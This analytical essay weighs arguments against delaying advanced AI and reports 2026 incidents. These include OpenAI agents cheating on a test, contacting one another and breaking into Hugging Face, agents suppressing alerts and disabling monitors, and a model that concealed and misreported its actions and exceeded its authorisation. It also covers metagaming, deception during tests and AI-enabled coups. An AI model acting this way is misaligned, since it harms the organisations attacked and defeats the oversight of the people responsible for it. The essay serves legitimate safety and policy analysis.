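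Suppose a delay that sacrifices little is justified once the chance of catastrophe reaches one in ten thousand. The median researcher in Grace's survey gave a figure at least 500 times as high. To get down to that threshold, a sceptic would have to give each of the four steps in the doomer case only a 10 per cent chance, assuming the earlier steps were true. If he accepts that superintelligence is coming, he would have to give each of the other three less than 5 per cent.

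## Second argument: mistakes can be corrected

Someone who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously can still oppose delay by arguing that people will find and fix AI's flaws long before it can kill them. The argument has three premises.

1. People make technologies safe mainly by using them, seeing what fails and repairing it.
2. AI will fail in small and visible ways before it can fail in large ones.
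3. Developers and governments will respond to the small failures.

If all three are true, releasing AI step by step is safer than waiting, because some faults appear only in use and people can't repair them until they've seen them.

In an essay quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, compare AI to cars. People kept driving while better roads, seat belts and the enforcement of traffic laws made driving safer. It is hard to imagine anyone designing all these measures before there was any traffic.

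OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the method worked on AI. The company's tests had missed several faults in a model built to work alone for long periods. After staff began to use it, the model once spent an hour getting round its restrictions and published a result on a public website, despite an instruction to share it only inside the company. OpenAI cut off access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions, since each one can look harmless by itself. When staff replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged the rest minor and restored staff access to the model.

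The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest defence of this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect organisations to try a new system on small tasks first and to trust it with important ones only after it has done well. Their example is a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal, its owners will switch it off and redesign it. A system that takes instructions too literally would therefore never be trusted with a decision on which many lives depend.

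A more intelligent system might behave well until it had enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers already test for it and can examine the inside of a model, and progress in AI improves methods of detecting deception as well as the ability to deceive. Narayanan and Kapoor would also put most of the protection outside the model, in secure computer networks, financial controls and checks on who buys dangerous biological materials. These defences work against both criminals and misaligned AI, and if one fails, another may hold.

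### Resilience as a policy

Following the scholars Marchant and Stevens, Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience as the capacity to deal with harm. They want governments to aim for it, which means expecting surprises and preparing to limit the damage. They think precaution, in which a government tries to identify a technology's risks and restrict it before anyone is hurt, suits AI badly because nobody can work out the risks in advance.

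Most of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would be useful however AI develops. They include early-warning systems, a duty to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers, more technical experts in government and more research on risks. Doomers can support all of these. But Narayanan and Kapoor also favour open-weight releases, wide access to AI for defenders, and several competing regulators, and they concede that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They ask policymakers to pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course may be difficult, since nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

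The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. It still supports some of the same policies, because if AI is unusually dangerous, it is more important not to slow down defenders while their adversaries improve. So the case for resilience doesn't depend on the premise that AI will go on failing in small ways, and accepting the case is not evidence for that premise.

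### Five conditions for learning from failure

Trial and error works only under certain conditions.

1. Someone notices the failure.
2. People survive it with enough control to try again.
3. Investigators can find its cause.
4. Someone has both the power and the will to act.
5. The lesson carries over to stronger systems.

The Comet, an early jet airliner, shows what happens without the third. One broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers changed the parts they suspected, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up, because nobody had yet found the real cause, metal fatigue. Investigators found it that year, and the aircraft industry has designed against it ever since.

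Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say the method has worked badly for social media. Researchers still disagree about which harms the companies have caused, competition pushes the companies towards more aggressive recommendations, and regulators have been slow. When a car fails, by contrast, people can usually tell, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. Even with cars, the method took a long time to work, because in the early decades people did not think safety was the manufacturer's responsibility.

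### Only one try

In the best-known doomer reply, Yudkowsky disputes the second condition. He has argued for years that humanity has to align a superintelligence on the first try. He accepts that people can make mistakes with an AI and learn from them as long as it is too weak to take over. But once it is strong enough, a mistake about its goals could kill everyone before anyone can correct it.

Earlier tests can't fully settle whether such a system is safe, because it could not have won in any of them, so even a hostile system had a reason to cooperate. People can find out how it behaves when it can win only once it has that ability.

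Accelerationists can answer that no sharp line separates the two periods. Whether an AI can take over depends on the defences around it as well as on its abilities, and defences can improve. A misaligned AI might also reveal the danger by trying too early and seizing some servers or a bank account years before any AI could seize a country.

This answer works well for an AI that is impatient or a poor judge of its chances, but less well for one that can tell when an attempt would fail, because that AI would wait. Warnings are therefore most likely to come from the systems least able to do lasting harm, and a period without warnings could mean that the systems have become either safer or more patient.

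### Behaving well only during tests

If a model can recognise a test, passing it is weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 models in 100 are misaligned and that the 80 aligned ones always pass. If the test catches 18 of the misaligned models, 82 models pass and 2 of those, about 2 per cent, are misaligned. If most of the misaligned models recognise the test and it catches only 2 of them, 98 models pass and 18 of those are misaligned. That is about 18 per cent, compared with 20 per cent before the test, so the developer has learned almost nothing. Adding more tests helps only if the models don't recognise those too.

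The agents that broke into Hugging Face, the AI-sharing platform, in July 2026 were thinking about their test, which was meant to show whether they could find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that most of them had already obtained the right answer by cheating. But some had read about the test online and believed that the scoring program would also check how they got the answer, so in many cases they went on attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's own scoring program made no such check, so they gained nothing by continuing.

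OpenAI calls this "metagaming", which means reasoning about how one is being trained or scored in order to score higher. It proves that today's models can form detailed beliefs about a test and act on them, but not that they put on good behaviour for the testers. In this case, thinking about the test made the agents behave worse, and people could read their written reasoning afterwards. It would be more worrying if models behaved well because they knew they were being tested, since the record would then look fine. Apollo Research, an AI evaluation company, will now examine unreleased OpenAI models for signs that they could "covertly work against their developers' intentions", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

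### Ten weeks of warnings

The Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented test of all five conditions. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, and had given them weaker safeguards than its customers' models have. The agents were not allowed to use the internet or contact one another, but they did both, then broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers. The dates below come from OpenAI, except for the 27 June alarm, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

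- **12 May:** an agent leaves the first message for other agents.
- **Late May:** an OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and sees agents on the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a security tool raises an alarm. Staff on call decide that the test doesn't need to stop.
- **4 July:** the agents' activity brings down an internal service. Over the next few days staff repair it, which happens to erase the messages, and restart the tests.
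- **8 July:** agents are exchanging messages and using the internet again.
- **11 July:** agents break into Hugging Face, and over the next day they spread through its systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing who is behind it.
- **19–20 July:** another alarm leads OpenAI to its own agents.

Nearly ten weeks passed between the first message and the discovery. Even then, OpenAI learned that it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face, which had noticed the attack first, had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

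The first condition therefore held only weakly. Several people saw parts of the problem, but those who handled the July outage didn't know what their colleagues had seen in May. Like the Comet's engineers, they repaired the damage without finding the cause, and the agents were back within days. The fourth condition also failed, because staff could have stopped the test on 27 June but decided not to.

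The failure was survivable. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that about 700 agents took part and that Hugging Face's security team needed two weeks to repair the damage. Nobody died, and investigators could read the agents' reasoning afterwards and work out much of what had gone wrong. During training, some agents had earned rewards for getting round obstacles in forbidden ways, which may have taught them to do this. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

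OpenAI then paused part of its training and began rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is impossible. Automatic monitors now read the reasoning of its more capable models in all training and testing that involves tools. If an alert is among the most severe, staff must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its present monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it made that estimate knowing what to look for, and the next failure may look different.

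Accelerationists can point out that the worst incident so far did limited harm and led to better safeguards. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". Doomers can reply that the agents left visible messages for weeks, that staff saw some of them, and that the break-in happened anyway. A more careful system would have given OpenAI less to notice. Outsiders also can't fully check why the early warnings didn't prevent the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research for an independent investigation, but only of the events from 7 to 13 July.

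The incident is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They expect people to trust systems with important tasks only after those systems have worked well on small ones. But the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had not released, and it did its damage during the test meant to measure how dangerous it was. Caution by customers can't prevent failures that happen before release.

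OpenAI's success with the long-running model doesn't remove this difficulty, because the lesson had not reached everyone who needed it, even within the company. OpenAI published its account of that success on 20 July, the day it connected its agents to the break-in. Close monitoring had protected the staff who used the long-running model, but it wasn't switched on for the tests that went wrong.

### Failures that came to light later

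In June, a month before the break-in, OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, according to California's complaint as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The case involved Medicare, Australia's public health system, and was in the news by late September. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that accidents mostly harm the country that regulates badly, which gives its government a reason to act. In this case the country affected was Australia, whose government had no say over how OpenAI, an American company, ran its tests.

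The break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to search its records for other cases. Searching the data, about 50 petabytes, could take months. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) adds that Hugging Face is the most severe case found so far.

That supports the accelerationists' claim that AI's failures have mostly been small, but gives less support to the claim that they are visible. An organisation can't strengthen its defences after an intrusion it doesn't know about, and other AI companies can't learn from a failure nobody has told them about. Bonta alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times and had made only 27 of the cases public. The total comes from OpenAI's own reports to his office and doesn't mean 80 confirmed attacks. No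 court has ruled on his claims.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem "that's been identified by every major AI lab" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The complaint may be fair, but it is not very reassuring about AI if every major lab has identified the same problem.

### The September pause

On 20 September another OpenAI research model got round its restrictions during training and used a public chatbot. This time a monitor flagged it after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In July the company had taken weeks. Still, if this alert was in the most severe class, staff exceeded their own 30-minute limit by about two hours.

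OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped letting them use tools. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found unknown weaknesses and ways onto the internet, which OpenAI closed before it resumed training on 1 October. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web's software uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli has since released corrected versions. Narayanan and Kapoor were right in this case that AI helps defenders, since people with no connection to OpenAI are now better protected.

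OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, while California says it lasted five, according to Infobae. OpenAI appears to count from the incident on 20 September and California from the announcement on 25 September.

Neither figure shows whether the pause was long enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported several further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. In November OpenAI agreed to give METR, Apollo Research and two other groups deeper access to its internal models, so outsiders may be able to check the next set of fixes.

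A pause for repairs is a short delay, so anyone who defends trial and error should accept stopping after a serious failure until investigators have found the cause. The Comet airliner flew again too soon, before engineers had found the cause of its crashes. To be consistent, accelerationists can oppose only a pause that begins before any failure or continues after the repair is done. Doomers think the relevant repair, a way to align superintelligence, is nowhere near done. Whether delay would help depends partly on how much researchers can learn about alignment without building stronger systems.

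### The model that OpenAI didn't release

In late September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its own tests had shown that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond what the user had authorised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

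Of the 2026 cases, this one fits the accelerationist argument best. OpenAI caught the problem before any customer had the model, and gave up a product launch because of it. The company also plans to investigate why the model got worse, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

Doomers point out that the model got worse in the first place. OpenAI had put extra staff and computing power into alignment since July, yet its next model was less honest than the last. Jain described a trade-off. The model had become less "lazy", meaning that it gave up less readily on difficult tasks, but a model that keeps going despite obstacles is also more likely to override limits set by its user. Customers want persistence, so the pressure to accept more of it will return with every new model. The tests also caught this model because it misbehaved during them, and they would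 have been less useful against one that waited until after testing to misbehave.

### Whether the repairs will last

OpenAI's long-running model shows why the fifth condition is difficult. It got around restrictions that had worked on earlier models, which stopped when they met an obstacle. The weakness was already there, but it took a more persistent model to expose it. A developer who had used the earlier models for years could have wrongly concluded that the restrictions were sound.

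A repair can also hide a fault. Christiano's observation that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly has a simple arithmetic behind it. Suppose that each round of retraining has a 30 per cent chance of removing a bad habit and a 10 per cent chance of teaching the model to conceal it. Otherwise the habit shows up again in the tests, and the developer tries another round. When the habit finally disappears from the tests, the chance that it is really gone is

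0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10) = 75 per cent,

however many rounds it took. More retraining doesn't help, because the developer stops at the first success, real or apparent. What helps is a better way to tell the two apart.

Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing its long-running model and for publishing the details. But in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* he complained that people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when this causes practical problems. If a model will get round its instructions whenever that helps it finish a task, blocking the workarounds it has used so far doesn't remove the tendency, and a stronger model that shares it will look for other workarounds.

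Accelerationists can reply that engineers often manage a danger without removing it. Banks employ people who would steal if they could, and rely on audits to stop them, which is enough as long as the auditors can follow what the employees are doing. OpenAI found some support for this argument when it had its agents attack its own systems. The agents found ways out, but none that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, as ANI quotes the company.

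This may become harder. The monitors depend largely on the notes a model writes as it works through a task, and on those notes giving a fair picture of what it is doing. The agents of July wrote down nearly everything. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) gives both claims but not how much harder supervision becomes, and a plaintiff naturally picks the findings that look worst for the defendant.

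Even a modest decline in people's ability to see failures would matter, because it would come as models become stronger. People can recover from a failure they miss while models are weak, but catching the first failure early becomes more important as models grow stronger.

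## Third argument: power over AI should be spread out

Someone can think advanced AI is very dangerous and still oppose a delay, because a delay requires giving somebody the power to impose it, and they might misuse that power or never give it back. People who argue this way often treat three separate claims as one.

1. Enforcing a delay needs a dangerously strong authority.
2. A delay entrenches the leading companies.
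3. Many competing AIs check one another better than a single controller would.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. A worldwide ban might need a frightening police force and still hurt the leading companies most. A pacing agreement among five companies needs no police force but might still benefit them. If a balance among many AIs would keep people safe, it might do so just as well after a two-year delay.

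### An authority strong enough to stop everyone

The worry about enforcement rests on three premises: that a delay works only if someone can stop everybody who would break it, that stopping everybody takes worldwide surveillance and force, and that an authority with such powers would probably abuse them or refuse to give them up.

The economist Robin Hanson writes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the powers a committee would need for a global pause "seem scary huge". He also doubts that the committee would ever end the pause. He says that committees with the power to hold back a big change until it seemed good have typically kept blocking it, and he knows of none that eventually let it through.

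Drug regulators look rather like the committee Hanson hasn't seen. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps each new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it works and is acceptably safe. It approves dozens of drugs a year this way, and few people fear that it will use this power to take over the government.

Hanson could reply that the agency's record does little to support delay. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complains in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that it is far too willing to hold drugs back, because people notice deaths in a medical experiment more than deaths from a late treatment. American doctors can also point to the results when another country approves a drug first, but a global AI committee would have no counterpart whose results could show that it was too cautious.

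Arms control is another case of restriction without tyranny. International inspectors visit nuclear sites in most of the world's countries without governing them. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen adds the examples of asbestos and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and says that people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, even very profitable ones. But a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and fairly easy to detect, while a finished AI model is a file that fits on a few disks.

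The force needed to impose a delay therefore depends on what it takes to build superintelligence. Today's most advanced models need data centres that draw as much power as a city, so an inspector could work from a short list of buildings. That won't last if methods keep improving. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of chips needed for a given result halves every year. A project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,100 in five years and about 100 in ten. To find 100 chips, inspectors would have to look inside ordinary offices. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) expects even faster progress, with a laptop probably able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now.

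So the second premise looks false for a delay of a year or two, but it comes closer to being true the longer a ban lasts. Supporters of a permanent ban therefore have to explain how it would deal with the laptops.

The third premise also has some support, though an authority can go wrong without becoming tyrannical. Buterin thinks armed forces are the most likely cause of a superintelligence disaster, and a government's safety laws would by default exempt its own forces. A delay that stopped companies but not armies could leave power in fewer hands. He also says that central authorities make simple errors, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. A single committee in charge of AI could make a similar error that affected the whole world.

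### The cartel charge

After Amodei's September essay on pacing, Dossier, a partisan newsletter hostile to the AI safety movement, accused him of trying to create "an AI cartel", a group of companies that agree to limit competition among themselves. It argued that outside monitors and government rules would cost more than small companies can pay, so the companies that raced ahead would be keeping others from catching up. It added that the evaluators would come from the same San Francisco circle as the people they evaluate, and reported that Vice President JD Vance had suggested the campaign might be a "Trojan horse" for the big companies.

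Dossier offers no evidence that Amodei secretly wants this. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on general AI for decades, gives a more generous account in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026). He grants that there are real risks and that much of what the pacing camp says is reasonable, but he finds the sincere worry "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest" and with a kind of elitism. He thinks people generally tell themselves that their motives are more coherent than they are.

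Goertzel also rejects the idea that the task is to get AI into the right hands. On his theory, any person, company or nation becomes grandiose and self-protective under enough pressure from rivals. That is as good a reason not to trust companies that want to race as it is not to trust Anthropic with special powers. Jensen Huang, whom Dossier praises for calling the doomers' campaign "made up", has a financial interest in the race because his company, Nvidia, sells chips to nearly everyone in it.

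A proposal can serve its backers' interests and still be good, so it is more useful to ask what the rules would do. Fixed compliance costs do favour large companies. If every company had to spend $50 million a year on evaluators and paperwork, that would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that takes in $100 million.

Lawmakers can exempt small developers by setting a cost threshold. SB-1047, a 2024 California bill, covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to adapt from an existing model. Buterin thought this answered the complaint that the bill threatened open-source AI. He later saw a different problem when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model close to the best of its day for about $6 million. If strong models become cheap to train, no cost threshold can cover every dangerous model without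 also burdening small companies.

A speed limit at the frontier would also let more companies catch up with the leader, an effect the cartel charge leaves out. Suppose the leading company is a year ahead of a follower, and a rule halves the speed of progress at the frontier but doesn't slow anyone behind it. The follower gains half a year of progress on the leader every year and draws level after two years. It then meets the same limit, so it can't overtake. The limit would therefore protect the enlarged leading group from any company that could have done better. Customers would lose something by that, but they wouldn't be facing a monopoly.

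Companies that negotiate the limit privately can easily write it in their own favour. A legislature can hear from their competitors before writing it, although large companies employ many lobbyists.

### How a few people could seize a country

Power over AI may become concentrated even if nobody interferes, contrary to what the cartel charge assumes. Only a handful of organisations already build the most advanced AI, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, expect that number to shrink. Training costs are rising quickly. Once AI does most AI research, the company with the best system may improve it so fast that the others can't keep up.

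Their main worry is that the winner could go on to seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and these people can refuse. Advanced AI could take over their jobs. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this would help someone seize power.

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally. Competition with other countries gives the armed forces a reason to adopt such systems in a hurry.
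- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company has his systems build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which passes it on to the one after. Eventually a loyal system ends up inside military robots that have passed every security test.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the strongest system to themselves and use it for weapons design, hacking, propaganda and political strategy.

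The scale could be enormous. By 2030 the largest AI company may be able to run about 10²³ computing operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion

copies of a system as capable as a top human expert. The plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army, either. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

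All this assumes far more capable AI than existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote *AI-enabled coups*, and they don't say how many leaders would attempt a coup. But solving alignment would not remove the danger, because a perfectly obedient AI is what a usurper needs. If alignment had failed without anyone noticing, the usurper might soon lose power. A commenter on a LessWrong post about the report points out that someone who uses AIs to seize power has to trust them with that power, and can't easily have people oversee them at the same time.

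Both camps can use this analysis. Davidson and colleagues think the risk is much higher when one project is far ahead. They advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless other risks make it necessary, to buy military AI from several suppliers, and to give independent groups access to the strongest systems. An accelerationist can fairly cite this against a delay in which governments merge the leading companies into a single careful project. It is a poor objection to a pause in which nobody builds superintelligence, because nobody would then have such a system under their control.

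Many people who fear concentrated power seem to prefer delaying AI to letting one group monopolise it. In 2023 Buterin ran nine polls on social media, asking whether people would rather see highly advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or monopolised by one group with a ten-year head start. The group was a company, a government or a multinational body, depending on the poll. A majority chose delay every time, and in seven of the nine polls by at least two to one. Nielsen points out that Buterin's followers tend to like decentralised alternatives to state money, so the polls can't be taken to represent the public. They are better evidence of what people who already care about decentralisation think.

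### What open-weight models spread

The usual remedy for concentration of power is to publish models' weights. An open-weight model keeps working even if its developer goes bankrupt, changes its terms or quarrels with a government, and outsiders can study it without permission. According to Dossier, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Salesforce and other companies warned Congress in 2026 against blanket restrictions on the most advanced open-weight models.

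So far the best open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed ones, and Buterin thinks there is a high chance that the most powerful models will be closed. While the lag lasts, a few companies control the most powerful systems, which could give them a decisive advantage if those systems speed up their own improvement. But the lag also gives defenders some time to prepare for abilities that everyone will soon have. So open weights, the accelerationists' favourite remedy, in effect already include a short delay, and work better because of it.

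Publishing a model also spreads less power than it seems to. Anyone can download the file, but only someone with a large data centre can run a million copies. Nielsen makes a similar point about his web browser, which is open source. In principle he can change it however he likes, but in practice he has to accept it as it is. He expects superintelligence to return some of this control to ordinary users, who could ask for changes, though he thinks that knowing what to ask for is a rare skill.

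### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

The e/acc movement hopes that many competing AIs would contain one another, which Buterin calls "polytheistic AI". This would work only if the AIs stayed roughly equal and opposed a bid for power instead of joining it, and if the balance protected humans as well as the AIs.

Buterin likes the idea but doubts that the AIs would stay equal. Ethereum has tried for years to stop any one program from running most of its network. The share of the most popular program, Prysm, fell from above 70 per cent to under 45, but only because people deliberately worked to reduce it. With AI, the leader could improve itself and get further ahead, and once AIs were stronger than people, nobody could restore the balance. Nielsen agrees, because in businesses that deal in information, one company often ends up with most of the market.

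Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, gives another reason to expect concentration of power. Large organisations waste a lot of effort getting people with different aims to work together. Copies of one AI would have much less trouble cooperating, so a single AI could profitably run a far larger part of the economy than any company does today.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that even a stable balance of power might leave people without influence. Governments and businesses have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people. A state that lives on income tax needs healthy, educated workers, and a company needs customers with wages to spend. That need weakens if AIs do the work, fight the wars and produce most of the culture. Companies and governments that hand decisions to AI gain an advantage over rivals that don't,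 so people can slowly lose the means to object without any AI rebelling.

More competition makes this worse, because anyone who keeps slow, expensive humans in charge will lose to rivals who don't. Even if power were evenly balanced among a thousand AIs in a market, that market might not need humans.

The argument is open to doubt because it is a forecast based on incentives, and no country has yet automated most of its work. People would also still own property and could vote for a share of the proceeds from automation while they had the chance. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this chance would shrink as money and influence moved to AI, because those who gained from the change could use their wealth to shape the laws.

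Nielsen offers chess as a counterexample to the claim that humans must lose control to better machines. Computers are far better at chess than people, yet people still run the game and hold the world championship. But organisers forbid players to use computers. Chess stayed human because they had the authority to do so, which is a problem for anyone who wants competition to decide whether humans keep control.

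### One reckless owner

Spreading a dangerous technology also increases the number of people who might misuse it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning helpful, and the rest have been grey, meaning they do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

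Nuclear weapons turned out to be difficult to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from glass, metal and a source of electricity. Nearly everyone would have chosen not to, but cities would still have been destroyed, because a few people among billions want to commit mass murder. He hypothesizes, without claiming to know, that technology will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and governing itself as a whole.

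One of Bostrom's imagined solutions is a tag that everybody wears, with cameras and microphones that stream to a monitoring centre. Buterin quotes the passage as an example of where the wish for safety can lead. The two approach the same trade-off from opposite sides, and some invented numbers help show what the trade-off depends on.

Suppose that 1,000 people or organisations each hold an AI that could cause a disaster, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing one in any year. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is

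1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

The alternative is a single controller with a 5 per cent yearly chance of abusing its power, which is much safer on these figures. The two risks are equal at about 51 holders, so spreading the technology among a dozen careful laboratories would still be safer than relying on that controller.

**Correlation.** The formula treats the holders as independent. In reality they may use the same model and face the same temptations. Suppose that in nine years out of ten each holder's chance is only 0.01 per cent, and in the tenth, perhaps because of a war or a newly discovered flaw, it is 0.91 per cent. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the yearly chance of at least one disaster falls to about 19 per cent:

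0.9 × (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.9909¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 0.19.

This is less comforting than it looks, because the disasters are no rarer on average, only bunched together. We should expect about nine in the bad year, when rescuers and defenders can least cope.

If secure computers, vaccines and the other holders' AIs stop 95 per cent of attempts, each holder's chance of success drops to 0.005 per cent and the total to 4.9 per cent, about the same as the controller's. If they stop 99 per cent, the total drops to 1 per cent, and spreading the technology is much safer than having one controller. Accelerationists have a point, because people who hold strong AI can use it to defend themselves. But these defences have to work against the first attack of each kind, and a controller also becomes safer if courts and auditors watch it.

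**Severity.** A thousand holders, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, cause one disaster a year on average, while the controller causes 0.05 abuses a year. So without any defences, spreading the technology does less harm only if an abuse by the controller is more than 20 times as bad as a holder's disaster. That is easy to believe if the holders' disasters are large cyberattacks and the abuse is a dictatorship that AI keeps in place for centuries. But if the holders' disasters are engineered plagues that could kill everyone, almost nothing can be 20 times as bad.

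A controller with a 5 per cent yearly risk of abusing its power has about a 10 per cent chance of doing so within two years and 40 per cent within ten, so the length of its control matters too. The 5 per cent figure also assumes that the controller has the AI. A body that only stops others from building it has inspectors and perhaps sanctions, which are much less useful for conquering the world. A ruler under a pause wouldn't have superintelligence, although people who object to delay as a route to tyranny often compare the free market with a ruler who does.

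### Defensive acceleration

Buterin's own answer is d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He argues that people should speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, provided that these don't put more power in a central authority. His favourite example is Switzerland, whose mountains help it survive as a small democracy with a weak central government. He wants technology to give everyone similar protection.

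In practice this means clean indoor air and fast vaccines against plagues, computers that are secure against hacking, and tools that help people judge what is true. Air filters are a good example because they protect people from a virus no matter who released it, and are nearly useless as weapons.

Buterin explains the position by describing what would go wrong without each of its parts. Without the emphasis on defence, it becomes e/acc for small developers, and the world lives with a constant risk of catastrophe or of a strongman who offers protection from it. Without decentralisation, it relies on a central authority that may be the danger. Without acceleration, it gives up enormous benefits and rewards whoever cheats. Guillaume Verdon, the e/acc founder, debated Buterin on a 2026 podcast, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. Verdon argued for pushing ahead as fast as possible,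 while Buterin wanted more care, to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control.

Buterin's plan relies on defensive technologies that take time to build, and superintelligence may arrive first. The critics he found most persuasive told him that general AI might be three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. If so, speeding up the good technologies isn't enough, and someone also has to slow the bad ones. Buterin accepted this and suggested two measures.

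The milder one is to make developers, users and companies that offer AI services legally liable for the harm their AI does. He would also consider holding the owners of hijacked equipment liable when an AI uses it in a catastrophe. That would give everyone a reason to secure their computers, but it would also punish some victims of the hack.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want a pause button able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Each industrial AI chip would stop working unless it received a signature every week from each of three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for all chips or none, so nobody could switch off a rival's chips while keeping their own running, and no army could quietly get an exemption. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*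 (2025) reports that when Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres in December 2025, Buterin answered that it was better to build this button than to slow AI down immediately.

The design is meant to address the worry about authority, but it gives each of the three bodies a veto over the world's AI. If each had a 5 per cent yearly chance of refusing to sign for a bad reason, such as a bribe or a diplomatic quarrel, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent a year. If the chips stopped only when all three refused, the chance would fall to about one in 8,000, but then one corrupt body could keep the machines running through a real emergency. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps because laptops would eventually catch up.

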